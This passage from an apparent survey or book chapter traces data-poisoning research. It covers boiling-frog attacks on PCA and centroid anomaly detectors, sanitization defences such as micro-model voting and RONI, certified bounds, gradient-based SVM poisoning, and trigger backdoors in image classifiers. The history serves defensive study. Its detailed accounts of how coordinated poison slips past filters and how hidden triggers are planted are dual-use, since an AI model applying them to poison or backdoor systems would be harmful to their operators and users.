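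*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* reports that when an adversary controls a share of ε/(1 + ε) or more of the data, no nontrivial class of rules can be learned to error ε, however many examples the learner has. Random errors are much less harmful. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach any desired accuracy when labels flip at random at a rate below one half, whereas an adversary's share of the data limits how low the error can go. Polygraph likewise tolerated 80% random noise but failed against noise chosen by an attacker.

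Kearns and Li also proved that, for some classes of rules, a learner given only positive or only negative examples tolerates less poison than one given both. Anomaly detectors usually learn from only one kind of example, traffic the operator presumes to be normal.

### Rotating the normal directions of a network

Some anomaly detectors ignore the content of messages and monitor traffic volumes across a whole network. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) attacked such a detector using data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. The data recorded the volume on each of 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 snapshots a week.

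Volumes on different links rise and fall together, partly because traffic from one site to another crosses several links. Principal component analysis (PCA) exploits this. It treats each snapshot as a point in a space with 54 dimensions and finds the direction in which the points vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Lakhina and colleagues, who proposed the detector in 2004, found that four directions were enough to describe normal traffic closely. The detector measures what they leave unexplained in a new snapshot:

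residual = ‖y − PPᵀy‖²

Here y is the snapshot minus the average, and the columns of P are the four directions. A large residual triggers an alarm. A denial-of-service attack, which floods one route with traffic, normally causes a large residual because it raises the volume on a combination of links whose volumes do not usually rise together.

An attacker can prepare for the flood by sending extra traffic along the same route while the detector is learning. Suppose a network has only two links and one normal direction, and traffic volumes on the links vary independently, with a variance of 9 on the first and 1 on the second. The main direction then lies along the first link. A flood that loads both links equally points 45° away from it, and half of the flood's squared length ends up in the residual. If the attacker adds traffic that fluctuates in the flood's direction with a variance of 8,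 the main direction turns by 22.5°, halfway towards the flood, and only 15% of the flood's squared length remains in the residual.

The extra traffic has to fluctuate because PCA finds the directions in which traffic varies most. A perfectly steady stream would change the average but not those directions. Rubinstein and colleagues tried two ways of producing the fluctuation from a single compromised site. One switched a fixed amount of traffic on and off at random. The other added more traffic when the site was already busy, and it worked better.

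On clean data the detector missed 4% of the floods. The better poisoning method raised that to 8% with about 4% extra traffic, and to 24% with about 10%. The traffic percentages are average increases in volume on the links along one route during the week before the attack, not shares of the whole training set. Giving the detector more than four directions did not protect it.

In the boiling-frog version, the attacker begins with a little extra traffic and adds more each week. The detector retrains every week, so training on the second week's traffic makes the third week's less anomalous. With weekly growth of 5%, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. If the increases compound, the poisoned links then carry about 16% more traffic than at the start.

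A patient attacker can thus avoid an obvious jump in traffic. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* similarly describes boiling-frog attacks as adding much less traffic while lengthening the poisoning only moderately. The slow increase also weakens any check that compares each week only with the one before, because a defender has to look back several weeks to see the full increase.

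### ANTIDOTE

A year later, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presented a defence based on robust statistics, methods that a small share of bad data cannot distort much. Ordinary PCA is vulnerable because it maximises variance. Variance depends on squared distances from the average, so a few extreme values can dominate it.

The nine values −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 have a variance of 1.3. Adding a single value of 20 raises the variance to 37, but the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, stays at 1. ANTIDOTE looks for the directions in which this more robust measure is largest, and replaces the rule that sets the alarm threshold.

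Poisoning that badly distorted the original PCA model had little effect on the robust one. Under attack, ANTIDOTE also kept a much better balance between missed attacks and false alarms than the original detector. It did this by reducing the influence of the poisoned snapshots, without identifying them or removing them from the training data.

Barreno and colleagues describe such protection by its breakdown point, the share of contaminated data at which an attacker can move a result at will. A single bad value can move an average any distance, while an attacker must control about half the data to do the same to a median. They add that changes that make a learner more robust in the worst case generally make it less effective on average.

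### How far a centre can drift

PAYL and several other detectors measure how far new traffic lies from an average, so the weakness of averages affects them directly. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated how quickly an attacker can move that average in the simplest of these detectors, the sphere-shaped one from the 2006 taxonomy. The sphere has a fixed radius r, and the detector does not train on points outside it, so no single point can move the centre very far.

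If the planned attack lies a distance D outside the boundary, the attacker must shift the centre by D towards the attack. Kloft and Laskov proved that the attacker gains most at each step by placing the poisoned point on the boundary, on the side facing the attack.

Suppose first that the detector began with n normal points and keeps everything it accepts, and that only the attacker sends new points:

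1. Each poisoned point lies at a distance r from the current centre. The k-th one joins an average over n + k points, so it moves the centre by r/(n + k).
2. After i poisoned points, the centre has moved by r[1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)], which is at most r ln(1 + i/n).
3. Setting this equal to D and solving for i gives i ≥ n(e^(D/r) − 1).

The number of poisoned points an attacker needs to shift the detector grows exponentially with the distance, because each point counts for less as the collection of data grows. Nelson and Joseph found this in 2006 and drew an optimistic conclusion. Kloft and Laskov objected that a detector that never discards old data cannot adapt when normal traffic changes, and adapting is the reason for retraining it.

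An adaptive detector keeps a fixed number of points, n, and drops one whenever it accepts another. In the simplest version, it removes the equivalent of one average point. Each poisoned point then moves the centre by r/n, however many came before, so the attacker needs only i = nD/r poisoned points. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average. Kloft and Laskov also examined a detector that drops the stored point nearest to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the data. In simulations, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned points, and in data with many dimensions it moved faster than under the simplest rule.

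With n = 1,000, the two formulas give these numbers of poisoned points:

| Distance the centre must move | All points kept | Window of 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 |
| r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3r | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5r | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The first row is the realistic one. Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a German research institute and compared them with 20 real exploits, representing each request by the three-byte sequences in it. All 20 exploits lay between 0.058r and 0.179r outside the sphere. At these distances the exponential curve is nearly straight, so unlimited memory would have increased the attacker's work by only a few per cent.

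They also ran the attack against a detector that held 250 points and dropped the nearest neighbour. The centre moved about half as fast as the formula for the simplest rule predicts, because the attacker had to build each poisoned point from a valid sequence of bytes. Even so, the detector accepted the exploits after the attacker had overwritten 2% to 35% of its points.

### Why normal traffic caps the drift

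So far the attacker has supplied every new point. In practice, normal traffic keeps arriving, and its average lies at the original centre. Once the centre has moved by D, each normal point pulls it back by D/n on average, while each poisoned point still pushes it forward by r/n. If a share ν of new points is poisoned, the expected change per point is

[νr − (1 − ν)D] / n

The push is constant, but the pull grows with D. They balance when νr = (1 − ν)D, which gives the largest expected shift:

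D = r · ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls a fraction ν of the traffic can move the detector's centre by an expected distance of at most rν/(1 − ν), where r is the detector's radius. This cap is 0.053r for an attacker with 5% of the traffic, 0.111r for one with 10%, and r for one with half. After i new points, counting both normal and attack traffic, the expected shift is the cap multiplied by 1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i, where n is the window size, so it approaches the cap as i grows. A larger window slows the drift but doesn't change the cap.

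An attack therefore fails if its distance outside the sphere exceeds the cap. (One passage of the paper reverses this inequality, but the derivation and the later experiments agree with the version given here.) To succeed at distance D, an attacker needs a share of at least (D/r)/(1 + D/r). This has the same form as the Kearns–Li limit, with D/r in place of ε, because in both cases the attacker's share must balance the honest share multiplied by the damage the attacker wants to do.

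For the 20 exploits, the formula gives critical shares between 5.5% and 15.2% of requests. Kloft and Laskov tested both ends of this range by simulating the attack. For the farthest exploit, with a predicted share of 15.2%, poisoning failed at 14% of traffic and succeeded at 16%. For the nearest, with a predicted share of 5.5%, it failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. They thought generating so much traffic could be prohibitively expensive on a busy site. A quiet site has less protection, since the same percentage amounts to far fewer requests.

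The derivation assumes that the detector accepts all normal points. As the centre moves, however, some normal points fall outside the sphere, and the detector rejects them and loses their pull. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a guard that stops learning or restores an earlier safe state when false alarms exceed a share α of normal traffic. The cap then becomes

D ≤ r · [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

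With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, the cap rises only from 0.053r to 0.058r. In their tests, an α of 0.5% was high enough that the guard did not disrupt normal operation.

The cap also depends on the attacker's share staying fixed. An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic indefinitely gets no further than 0.053r, but increasing the share each week raises the cap. The boiling-frog attack on PCA grew in this way. An attacker could not have defeated the centroid detector just by waiting, but could have increased the volume slowly enough to avoid notice. A real change in normal traffic would also weaken the guarantee, because normal traffic would no longer pull the centroid towards its original position.

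### Neural detectors in industrial control

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) later tested gradual poisoning on neural-network detectors that monitor sensor readings in industrial plants. These detectors use an autoencoder, which compresses a stretch of readings into a shorter code and reconstructs the readings from it. An autoencoder trained on normal operation reconstructs normal readings well, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

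In this scenario, the attacker controls a sensor and might want to report a low water level in a full tank so that the tank overflows. The plant periodically retrains the detector on new readings that did not trigger an alarm, so the attacker has to introduce false readings in steps small enough for the current detector to accept. The attacker succeeds only if the retrained detector eventually accepts the planned attack and still raises no false alarms on ordinary data.

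Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two algorithms to generate the poison. One interpolates between readings, and the other works backwards through the training process to estimate how each change to the data would affect the trained network. The algorithms could hide only a few types and sizes of attack. On SWaT, a widely used set of recordings from a water-treatment testbed, the detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks.

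Their attacker knew the network's weights, the learning method and the retraining schedule, so lack of knowledge about the system can't explain the failures. But the attacker had less freedom than one who poisons a web detector. The false readings go to the plant's controller as well as the detector, and they have to remain plausible alongside other readings that obey the physics of the process. Each altered reading also affects several reconstructions at once, because the detector processes overlapping stretches of time.

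Kravchik and Shabtai's result is weaker evidence of safety than the cap on the centroid detector. Kloft and Laskov derived the attacker's best available step, so they could bound what any attacker would gain under their assumptions. Kravchik and Shabtai showed only that two algorithms failed on ten attacks from one dataset, and a better algorithm might succeed. Their title alludes to the boiling frog, but their related-work section doesn't mention the PCA or centroid experiments. It discusses more recent attacks on classifiers and on a network-traffic autoencoder.

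## 2008–2018: Removing poison from training data, and attacks that survived

ANTIDOTE limited the influence of poisoned traffic, while other defenders tried sanitization, which meant removing the poison from the training data. They faced a circular problem because someone who could already recognise every attack would have little need to train a detector, and a filter that learns what is suspicious from the same data can also learn from the poison.

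### A vote among small models

Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Data Sanitization*, proposed in 2007 that anomaly detectors should clean their data as a first phase of training. A year later, Cretu and colleagues tested a fuller version on 500 hours of traffic to three servers. It works like this:

1. Cut the first 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and train a small detector, or micro-model, on each. This gives 100 micro-models.
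2. Let every micro-model label each packet from the next 100 hours as normal or abnormal.
3. Work out the share of micro-models that call the packet abnormal. The votes can count equally or in proportion to the number of packets in each slice.
4. Discard the packet if that share exceeds a threshold V, and train the final detector on the rest.

The method assumes that each attack is confined to a small part of the training period. Worm outbreaks usually are, because administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines. If a share p of the micro-models has learned an attack as normal, the other 1 − p classify it as abnormal, so the vote removes the attack only if 1 − p is greater than V. The slices need to be short enough that a brief outbreak spoils only a small share of the models, but long enough to contain sufficient traffic to learn from.

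Cretu and colleagues tried the vote with PAYL and with Anagram, a detector that looks at longer sequences of bytes. They used the last 100 hours for testing.

| Detector and server | Attacks detected, before → after | False alarms, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% → 100% | 0.07% → 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% → 100% | 0.01% → 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% → 100% | 0.04% → 0.10% |
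| PAYL, www1 | 0% → 77% | 0.84% → 6.64% |
| PAYL, www | 40% → 61% | 6.02% → 10.43% |
| PAYL, lists | 64% → 87% | 64.14% → 2.40% |

Without sanitization, Anagram missed every attack because its training traffic contained the same attacks. Using signatures from Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, to remove known attacks from that traffic raised Anagram's detection rate to only 17–20%.

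The 100% rate is less impressive than it looks, because nobody knew every attack in the traffic and the rate covers only those the researchers had identified, between 70 and 99 packets per server. The results they reported also came from the settings that worked best.

PAYL's false alarms are a bigger problem. On www1, a false-alarm rate of 6.64% would mean about 51,000 alarms in a test set of 775,000 packets, 99 of which were attacks. Cretu and colleagues suggested sending suspect packets to a heavily monitored copy of the server to check whether they did any harm. They estimated that, with a monitor that makes requests take 44 times as long, the average request would take 4% longer under Anagram and 3.9 times as long under PAYL.

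### The same packet in every slice

Suppose there are 100 micro-models with equal votes, the threshold V is 0.35, and a model accepts a packet if its slice contained a copy. If an attacker sends 10,000 copies within one slice, the other 99 models vote against the packet and the defender discards it. If the attacker instead sends one copy in each of 65 slices, only 35 models vote against it, which does not exceed the threshold. The packet stays in the data, and the final detector learns it as normal. The total number of copies is therefore a poor guide to whether this defence will hold.

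In an extreme test, Cretu and colleagues put a known attack packet into every slice and into the traffic used to train the final detector. With V at 0.35, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to 29%, 38% and 36% on the three servers. False alarms hardly changed, so an operator would have had no warning. If www1 was as busy during training as during the test, one copy per slice would be about 100 packets in 2.3 million, or 0.004%.

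Spreading the poison across slices works only if the attacker repeats the same content. In another test, the team put 20 samples of scrambled attack code into each of the 100 slices, with every sample scrambled differently. All the micro-models rejected the 100 further samples in the later traffic, because on average 82% of the byte sequences in them were new.

To counter persistent attacks, Cretu and colleagues had the sites share their models of abnormal traffic. An attack that fills one site's training data may be rare at another, where the vote removes it. Poisoning each server with each of four attacks reduced average detection to between 45% and 52%, and sharing the models restored it to 100%. Deleting every feature that appeared in another site's abnormal model took less than half a minute but increased false alarms. Rechecking the packets avoided that increase but took 11 to 33 minutes.

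In these tests, the other two sites were always clean. An attacker who could poison all three at once would defeat the repair, and a dishonest participant could describe ordinary traffic as abnormal so that the others discard it. Cretu and colleagues left that problem for later work.

The boiling-frog attack on the PCA detector also survived a simple form of cleaning. Huang and colleagues explain that before each retraining, the defender removed every anomaly the detector had found, but earlier poison had already made the detector more permissive.

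### Testing each message for harm

The SpamBayes researchers judged training messages by their effect. Their method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains a filter with and without a message and discards the message if it makes the filter noticeably less accurate. Barreno and colleagues describe the fullest version:

1. Start with about 1,000 sorted messages. From these, draw three training sets of 100 messages, each with a separate "quiz" set of 100.
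2. For each candidate message, train on each set with and without the candidate, and compare how much legitimate mail and how much spam the two filters recognise in the quiz.
3. Average the changes over the three pairs, and do the same for 50 ordinary messages kept aside for comparison.
4. Reject the candidate if either change is more than three standard deviations below the median for the ordinary messages.

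The small training sets make the harm visible. If half of the 100 messages are spam, one added attack message makes up about 2% of the spam. In a mailbox with 5,000 spam messages, reaching the same share would take about 100 attack messages. One dictionary message can therefore do roughly as much damage in the test as 100 would do in the real mailbox.

In the first trial, Nelson and colleagues used even smaller sets, with 20 messages for training and 50 for testing. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values separated the two groups perfectly.

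The larger trial by Barreno and colleagues included dictionary attacks and focused attacks, which are meant to block one particular message. In each case, the attacker supplied 1% of the roughly 1,000 messages in the mailbox.

| Attack | What the filter should recognise as legitimate | Recognised without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible word | All legitimate mail | 4.6% | 95% |
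| Common Usenet words | All legitimate mail | 47% | 95% |
| English dictionary | All legitimate mail | 66% | 95% |
| Focused, half the words guessed | The target message | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all words guessed | The target message | 0% | 21% |

RONI rejected every dictionary message, but it caught only 7% of focused messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Better guesses made the attack slightly easier to detect because more of the attack's words also occurred in the quiz messages.

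A test of overall accuracy misses targeted attacks because the test set rarely contains anything like the target. Suppose the poison changes how the filter classifies one in 10,000 legitimate messages. A test set with 50 legitimate messages has about a 0.5% chance of including an affected one. To raise that chance to 95%, the defender would need about 30,000 legitimate messages, and a single extra error among so many would look like chance. Adding messages similar to the target would make the attack easier to detect, but the defender doesn't know which messages to add because only the attacker knows the target.

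RONI also relies on each poisoned example doing visible harm by itself. Suppose a filter ignores any word found in fewer than three messages. One poisoned message full of new words has no effect on it, but three messages with the same new words can do a lot of damage. RONI tests candidates one at a time, so it would accept all three.

### Bounding what the remaining poison can do

These experiments tested the defences against particular attacks, so a cleverer attack might still succeed. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated a limit on the damage from any attack that passes a given filter. They cite Cretu's team for data sanitization and Barreno's for the causative attack, which links their paper directly to the detector work. They also credit a 2012 paper by Biggio and colleagues with the first study of poisoning against classifiers,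 although the attack on SpamBayes came four years earlier.

They studied two filters for data with two classes. The sphere filter discards any example too far from the average, or centroid, of its class. The slab filter draws a line through the two centroids and discards any example whose position along that line is too far from the centroid of its class. The defender then trains a linear classifier on what remains by minimising its loss, a penalty that is never negative and grows as a prediction gets worse.

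The attacker adds ε poisoned examples for each clean one and knows both the filter and all the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues bounded the damage with this argument:

1. Pick any classifier θ. Its total loss on the clean and poisoned data, divided by the number of clean examples, is at most its average clean loss plus ε times its loss on the worst example that the filter lets through.
2. Training minimises the total loss, so the classifier that the defender ends up with has a total no higher than that of θ.
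3. Losses are never negative, so the trained classifier's loss on the clean data alone can't exceed this total either.

Every θ therefore gives a ceiling on the damage, and the lowest ceiling is the most informative:

worst-case loss ≤ min over θ of [average clean loss of θ + ε × largest loss of θ on any permitted example]

Suppose a classifier has an average loss of 0.03 on clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any example the filter lets through. With ε = 0.3, the ceiling is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. If the filter let through an example with a loss of 5, the ceiling for the same classifier would be 1.53, which is too high to offer any protection.

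The bound is approximate. It assumes that loss on the training data is close to loss on new data, and that the filter does not remove clean examples that matter.

To find the lowest upper limit on the damage, the algorithm repeatedly looks for the permitted example that the current classifier handles worst and adjusts the classifier to handle it better. The examples it collects form an attack, so a defender gets a concrete demonstration of damage as well as the limit. On two image datasets, the attack did nearly as much damage as the limit allowed.

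| Dataset | Clean examples | Centroids used by the filter | Poison added | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 13,007 | True | 30% | At most 4% in attacks; certified limit 7% |
| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 1,800 | True | 30% | At most 4% in attacks; certified limit 10% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | True | 3% | Rose from 12% to 23% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | Computed from poisoned data | 30% | Rose from 1% to 40% |
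| Dogfish | 1,800 | Computed from poisoned data | 30% | Rose from 1% to 22% |

The percentages of added poison are relative to the clean data, so adding 30% makes poison 23% of all examples, and adding 3% makes it 2.9%.

In the first three rows, the filter uses the true centroids, which no real defender knows. Even with that advantage, 750 added reviews nearly doubled the error on IMDB. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant features. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of which are little help in predicting whether the reviewer liked the film. An ordinary review lies far from the average because it contains uncommon words. The sphere must be large enough to include such reviews, so an attacker can choose which uncommon words to put in a review and still stay inside it. SpamBayes had also been most vulnerable through its rarer words.

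The certificate guarantees less than its name may suggest. A developer has to compute it on clean data, so it helps in choosing a defence but can't guarantee that a system already in use is safe. It limits average loss, which a targeted attack may barely change. Its upper limit also requires a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training could get stuck, and the losses of neural networks generally aren't convex.

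### How poisoned examples protect one another

In the last two rows of the table, the defender has to estimate the centroids from poisoned data. Suppose 100 clean points have an average of 0, and a filter discards anything more than 10 from the average. One poisoned point at 12 moves the average to 0.12 but is still 11.88 away from it, so the filter removes the point. Thirty poisoned points at 12 move the average to 2.77, which leaves them 9.23 away, so the filter keeps them all. A clean point at −8 is now 10.77 away, so the filter removes it.

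In general, m poisoned points at the same place survive a filter of radius r alongside n clean points if they lie within r(1 + m/n) of the original average, which is up to r·m/n beyond the old boundary. Kloft and Laskov found the same limit for the drifting centroid detector, rν/(1 − ν), where ν/(1 − ν) is the ratio of poisoned to clean points. Their attacker had to approach the limit gradually because the detector compared each new point with the current centre. If a filter computes its centre from the whole dataset, the attacker can reach the limit in one step.

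The attacker of MNIST-1-7 could also exploit the slab filter. Nearly all the poison was at one spot, which shifted one centroid and changed the direction of the line between the two class centroids. The filter then measured distance in the wrong direction and accepted poison far beyond the opposite class's centroid.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang built on this coordination in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), with attacks designed to pass a range of common filters. They also improved the 2017 attack, partly by using "decoy parameters", the settings of a deliberately bad classifier, to guide the choice of poison.

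Coordinating poisoned examples helps even against filters that don't use a centre. One such filter discards any example whose fifth-nearest neighbour is too far away. It would discard a single unusual example, but six placed close together all pass because each has the other five as neighbours. Another kind of filter discards examples with a high loss after a first round of training. A single mislabelled review has little influence on a classifier trained on 25,000 others, so its loss stays high. Hundreds of similar ones have enough combined influence that the classifier learns to fit them, and their loss falls. Steinhardt and colleagues had observed in 2017 that a classifier fitted the poison almost perfectly once there was enough of it.

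The packet repeated in every time slice survived the vote for the same reason. The copy in each slice trained that slice's micro-model to accept the copies in the others. Such filters remove examples that are rare or isolated, so an attacker who controls many examples can evade them by making the poisoned ones numerous and similar to one another.

A defender can try to avoid this circularity by using trusted data that the attacker has not touched. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* warns that attackers may then target the trusted data, since correctly labelled poison may get past the people who check it. Defenders can also replace the ordinary average with a more robust estimate, as ANTIDOTE had done for variance. By 2017, theorists had robust methods for high-dimensional data, but Steinhardt and colleagues pointed out that the guarantees of these methods applied only to particular algorithms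 and did not give useful error limits for a specific dataset.

### What sanitization cost each side

Sanitization did stop crude attacks. Cretu and colleagues added Code Red and several other real worms to their traffic, each in a small fraction of the slices, and the detectors trained on sanitized data recognised every one. Steinhardt and colleagues found that copying clean images with the opposite label did little damage against the filters with true centroids. An older method, which moves poisoned points step by step to increase the error, also did much worse than their own attack.

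Attackers needed more time, knowledge or data to get past these defences. To beat the vote in the example above, an attack must appear in slices that add up to 195 hours, whereas an unsanitized detector could learn it from a single burst. Under RONI, an attacker who knew only the victim's language could no longer ruin the whole filter and had to predict the content of a particular email. Steinhardt and colleagues could certify that filters that computed their own centroids protected both image datasets when the attacker added up to 5% poison. Causing the 40% error took six times as much poison.

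RONI also had drawbacks for defenders. With no attack under way, it discarded about 3% of ordinary messages, and the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes recognised fell from 97% to 95%. The share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some ordinary messages had made the filter less accurate. Barreno and colleagues also warned that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which the filter most needs to learn from.

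RONI required so much computation that it was practical only in some settings. It increased training time about a hundredfold in the unoptimised experiments, even though each test filter learned from only about 100 messages. A spam filter can retrain on that many messages almost instantly, but a developer can't retrain a large language model for every document in its training data.

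## 2011–2021: From breaking detectors to planting backdoors

Most attacks on detectors began with someone studying one system's rules for a weakness, such as the order in which Polygraph merges clusters. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) replaced much of that study with a calculation. It showed how to compute a harmful training example for the support vector machine, a widely used general-purpose classifier, whatever it sorts.

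Two of the three authors had already worked on attacks against detectors. Blaine Nelson had helped write the 2006 taxonomy and the papers on the SpamBayes attack and ANTIDOTE. Pavel Laskov and Marius Kloft had worked out how far an attacker can move the center of a centroid detector.

### Calculating a harmful example

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap between them as possible. Training gives each example i a weight αᵢ between 0 and a cap C. Examples that lie safely on the correct side get a weight of 0 and have no influence. Those at the edge of the gap get something between 0 and C, and those inside it or on the wrong side get C. In the simplest version, the classifier scores a new input x as

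f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the example's class, b is a constant, and the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. The attacker looks for the poisoned example x_c that maximises the classifier's total loss on a separate set of validation examples:

L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

An example adds nothing to the loss if the classifier gets it right with a score of at least 1. It adds 0.6 if the classifier gets it right with a score of only 0.4, and 3 if the score is 2 on the wrong side.

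The difficulty is that f depends on x_c through training, so the attacker seems to need a new SVM for every position of the poisoned example. Biggio and colleagues avoided this as follows:

1. Copy an example from the class under attack, give it the other class's label, and train the SVM with it.
2. Work out how the weights and b would respond to a tiny movement of the poisoned example. The conditions that define the SVM's solution must still hold after the movement, which gives a set of linear equations for the changes.
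3. Use those changes to find the direction in which L rises fastest, and move the poisoned example a small step that way.
4. Update the SVM and repeat until L stops rising noticeably.

The equations hold only while no example moves between the three groups (zero weight, full weight and in between), so the steps have to be small. The method can also stop at a position that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. But it works for SVMs with curved boundaries, where earlier methods could specify a harmful point only in a transformed space and had no practical way to find a matching real input.

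The team tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images per test. In the published example runs, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. That image was about 1% of the training data, and the Kearns–Li theorem guarantees an attacker with that share an error rate of only about 1%. As with SpamBayes, the practical damage was many times the theoretical minimum. Much of the damage came from the calculation, since the mislabelled starting image did much less harm than the finished one. But the results varied widely between runs on such small training sets, and the attacker knew all the training data.

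The attacker also chose the poisoned example's label. Biggio and colleagues, who left this problem for later work, called it an important practical limitation because an attacker can send any email but the recipients decide whether it is spam. Nelson's attack on SpamBayes and the red herring attacks of 2006 had already worked with correct labels.

They also wrote that researchers had previously studied poisoning "only for simple anomaly detection methods". They cite the attack on the spam filter SpamBayes, which is a classifier rather than an anomaly detector, but only for the idea of using substitute training data. A follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), gave a fuller account, describing poisoning as a threat to any classifier that retrains on data collected in use and citing seven other publications with examples.

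### A model that passes its tests

The SVM attacker wants as many errors as possible, so anyone who tests the classifier will notice that something is wrong. In 2017, two teams changed the attacker's goal to planting a backdoor.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a neural network or downloads a trained one. The customer tests the network on private images and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. A malicious trainer therefore has to keep accuracy high on ordinary images while making the network misclassify images that contain a chosen trigger.

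This attacker controls the whole training process and could set the network's weights by hand, which goes beyond data poisoning. In practice, the team mostly added copies of training images to the training set, each with the trigger and a false label. They took this technique from the 2011 survey by Huang and colleagues.

Their first trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the corner of a handwritten digit. In one version of the attack, they trained the network to read each marked digit as the next one up. It did so more than 99% of the time, and its average error on unmarked digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained on clean data. The smallest share of poisoned images the team highlighted was 10% of the training data.

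They then put stickers on stop signs:

| Sticker | Accuracy on clean signs (honest network: 90.0%) | Marked stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

When the trigger was the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The averages don't show this drop, but a customer who tested each type of sign separately might have noticed it. The attack also worked outside the dataset. When the team stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the network classified the photograph as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

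A customer who retrained a poisoned network could weaken the backdoor without removing it. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network that misclassified nearly all American signs with the sticker, and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the sticker. The corresponding figures for an unpoisoned network were 72.7% and 70.2%.

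### Five images, or fifty

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who can add a few images to the training data but knows neither the network nor the rest of the data. The target is a face-recognition system that controls access to a building, and the attacker wants it to mistake an intruder for an employee.

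In the simplest attack, they added five slightly altered copies of one person's photograph to about 600,000 training images and labelled them as someone else. In all ten repetitions of the experiment, the trained network identified every new variation of that photograph as the second person. Its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poison.

A more general trigger, such as a pair of glasses that anyone can wear, required more poisoned images. With purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images produced a success rate of about 90%, even when the glasses were only faintly visible in the training images. With large black-framed glasses that were equally faint in training, the attack succeeded only 7% of the time, also with 57 images, although 577 images were enough for every pair tested.

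The 57 poisoned images were just 0.0095% of the training data, but that figure understates how heavily the attack poisoned the label it targeted. The data covered 1,283 people, with an average of about 470 images each, and all 57 poisoned images carried the same name. They would make up about 11% of the images under an average person's name. The network also trained on the same number of images for each person in every pass through the data, so images of other people did little to dilute the poison.

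Chen and colleagues tried three defences:

- Counting the images under each name did not expose the target, because the numbers were already very uneven.
- Discarding the 5% of images furthest from the average of the whole training set removed none of the poisoned ones. This is a version of the sphere that detectors had used, and it fails here because a face with faint glasses is an ordinary image in most respects.
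- Starting from a network trained on 2.6 million clean faces, and training only its last layer on the poisoned data, helped against some triggers but not others. One pattern of random dots needed only 11 poisoned images to succeed 99.9% of the time.

The team wrote that, unlike their own work, most earlier poisoning aimed to reduce a model's overall accuracy and often needed about 20% of the training data. That was a fair description of many recent papers, but the 2006 taxonomy, which they cite, already had a category for targeted attacks, and Nelson and colleagues had attacked single emails in 2008. The two 2017 papers added the trigger, which lets the attacker decide after training which inputs the model will get wrong.

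### Leaving a feature out and putting one in

The red-herring attack of 2006 resembles a backdoor in reverse. Both attacks use the training data to tie a label to a feature that the attacker controls and that has nothing to do with the correct answer. A conjunction signature requires every feature it lists, so the attacker evades it by leaving the spurious one out. With a backdoored network, the attacker adds the spurious feature, called the trigger, because its presence is enough to produce the label.

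Testing on held-out data can also miss both attacks. If every captured copy of a worm contains the red herrings, a signature that requires them will match all the copies, including the held-out ones. The fault appears only when the attacker changes the worm.

A backdoor can last longer than a red herring. Each red herring stops working once a defender captures a worm without it, but ordinary data do not correct a backdoor. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner of every clean digit image was dark, so no clean image contradicted what the network had learned about bright pixels there. An attacker can use the same trigger until someone discovers it.

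Newsome's worms were correctly labeled, but both teams in 2017 relied on false labels, such as a photograph of one person under another's name. Someone who checked the images by hand could have caught these.

### Correct labels, again

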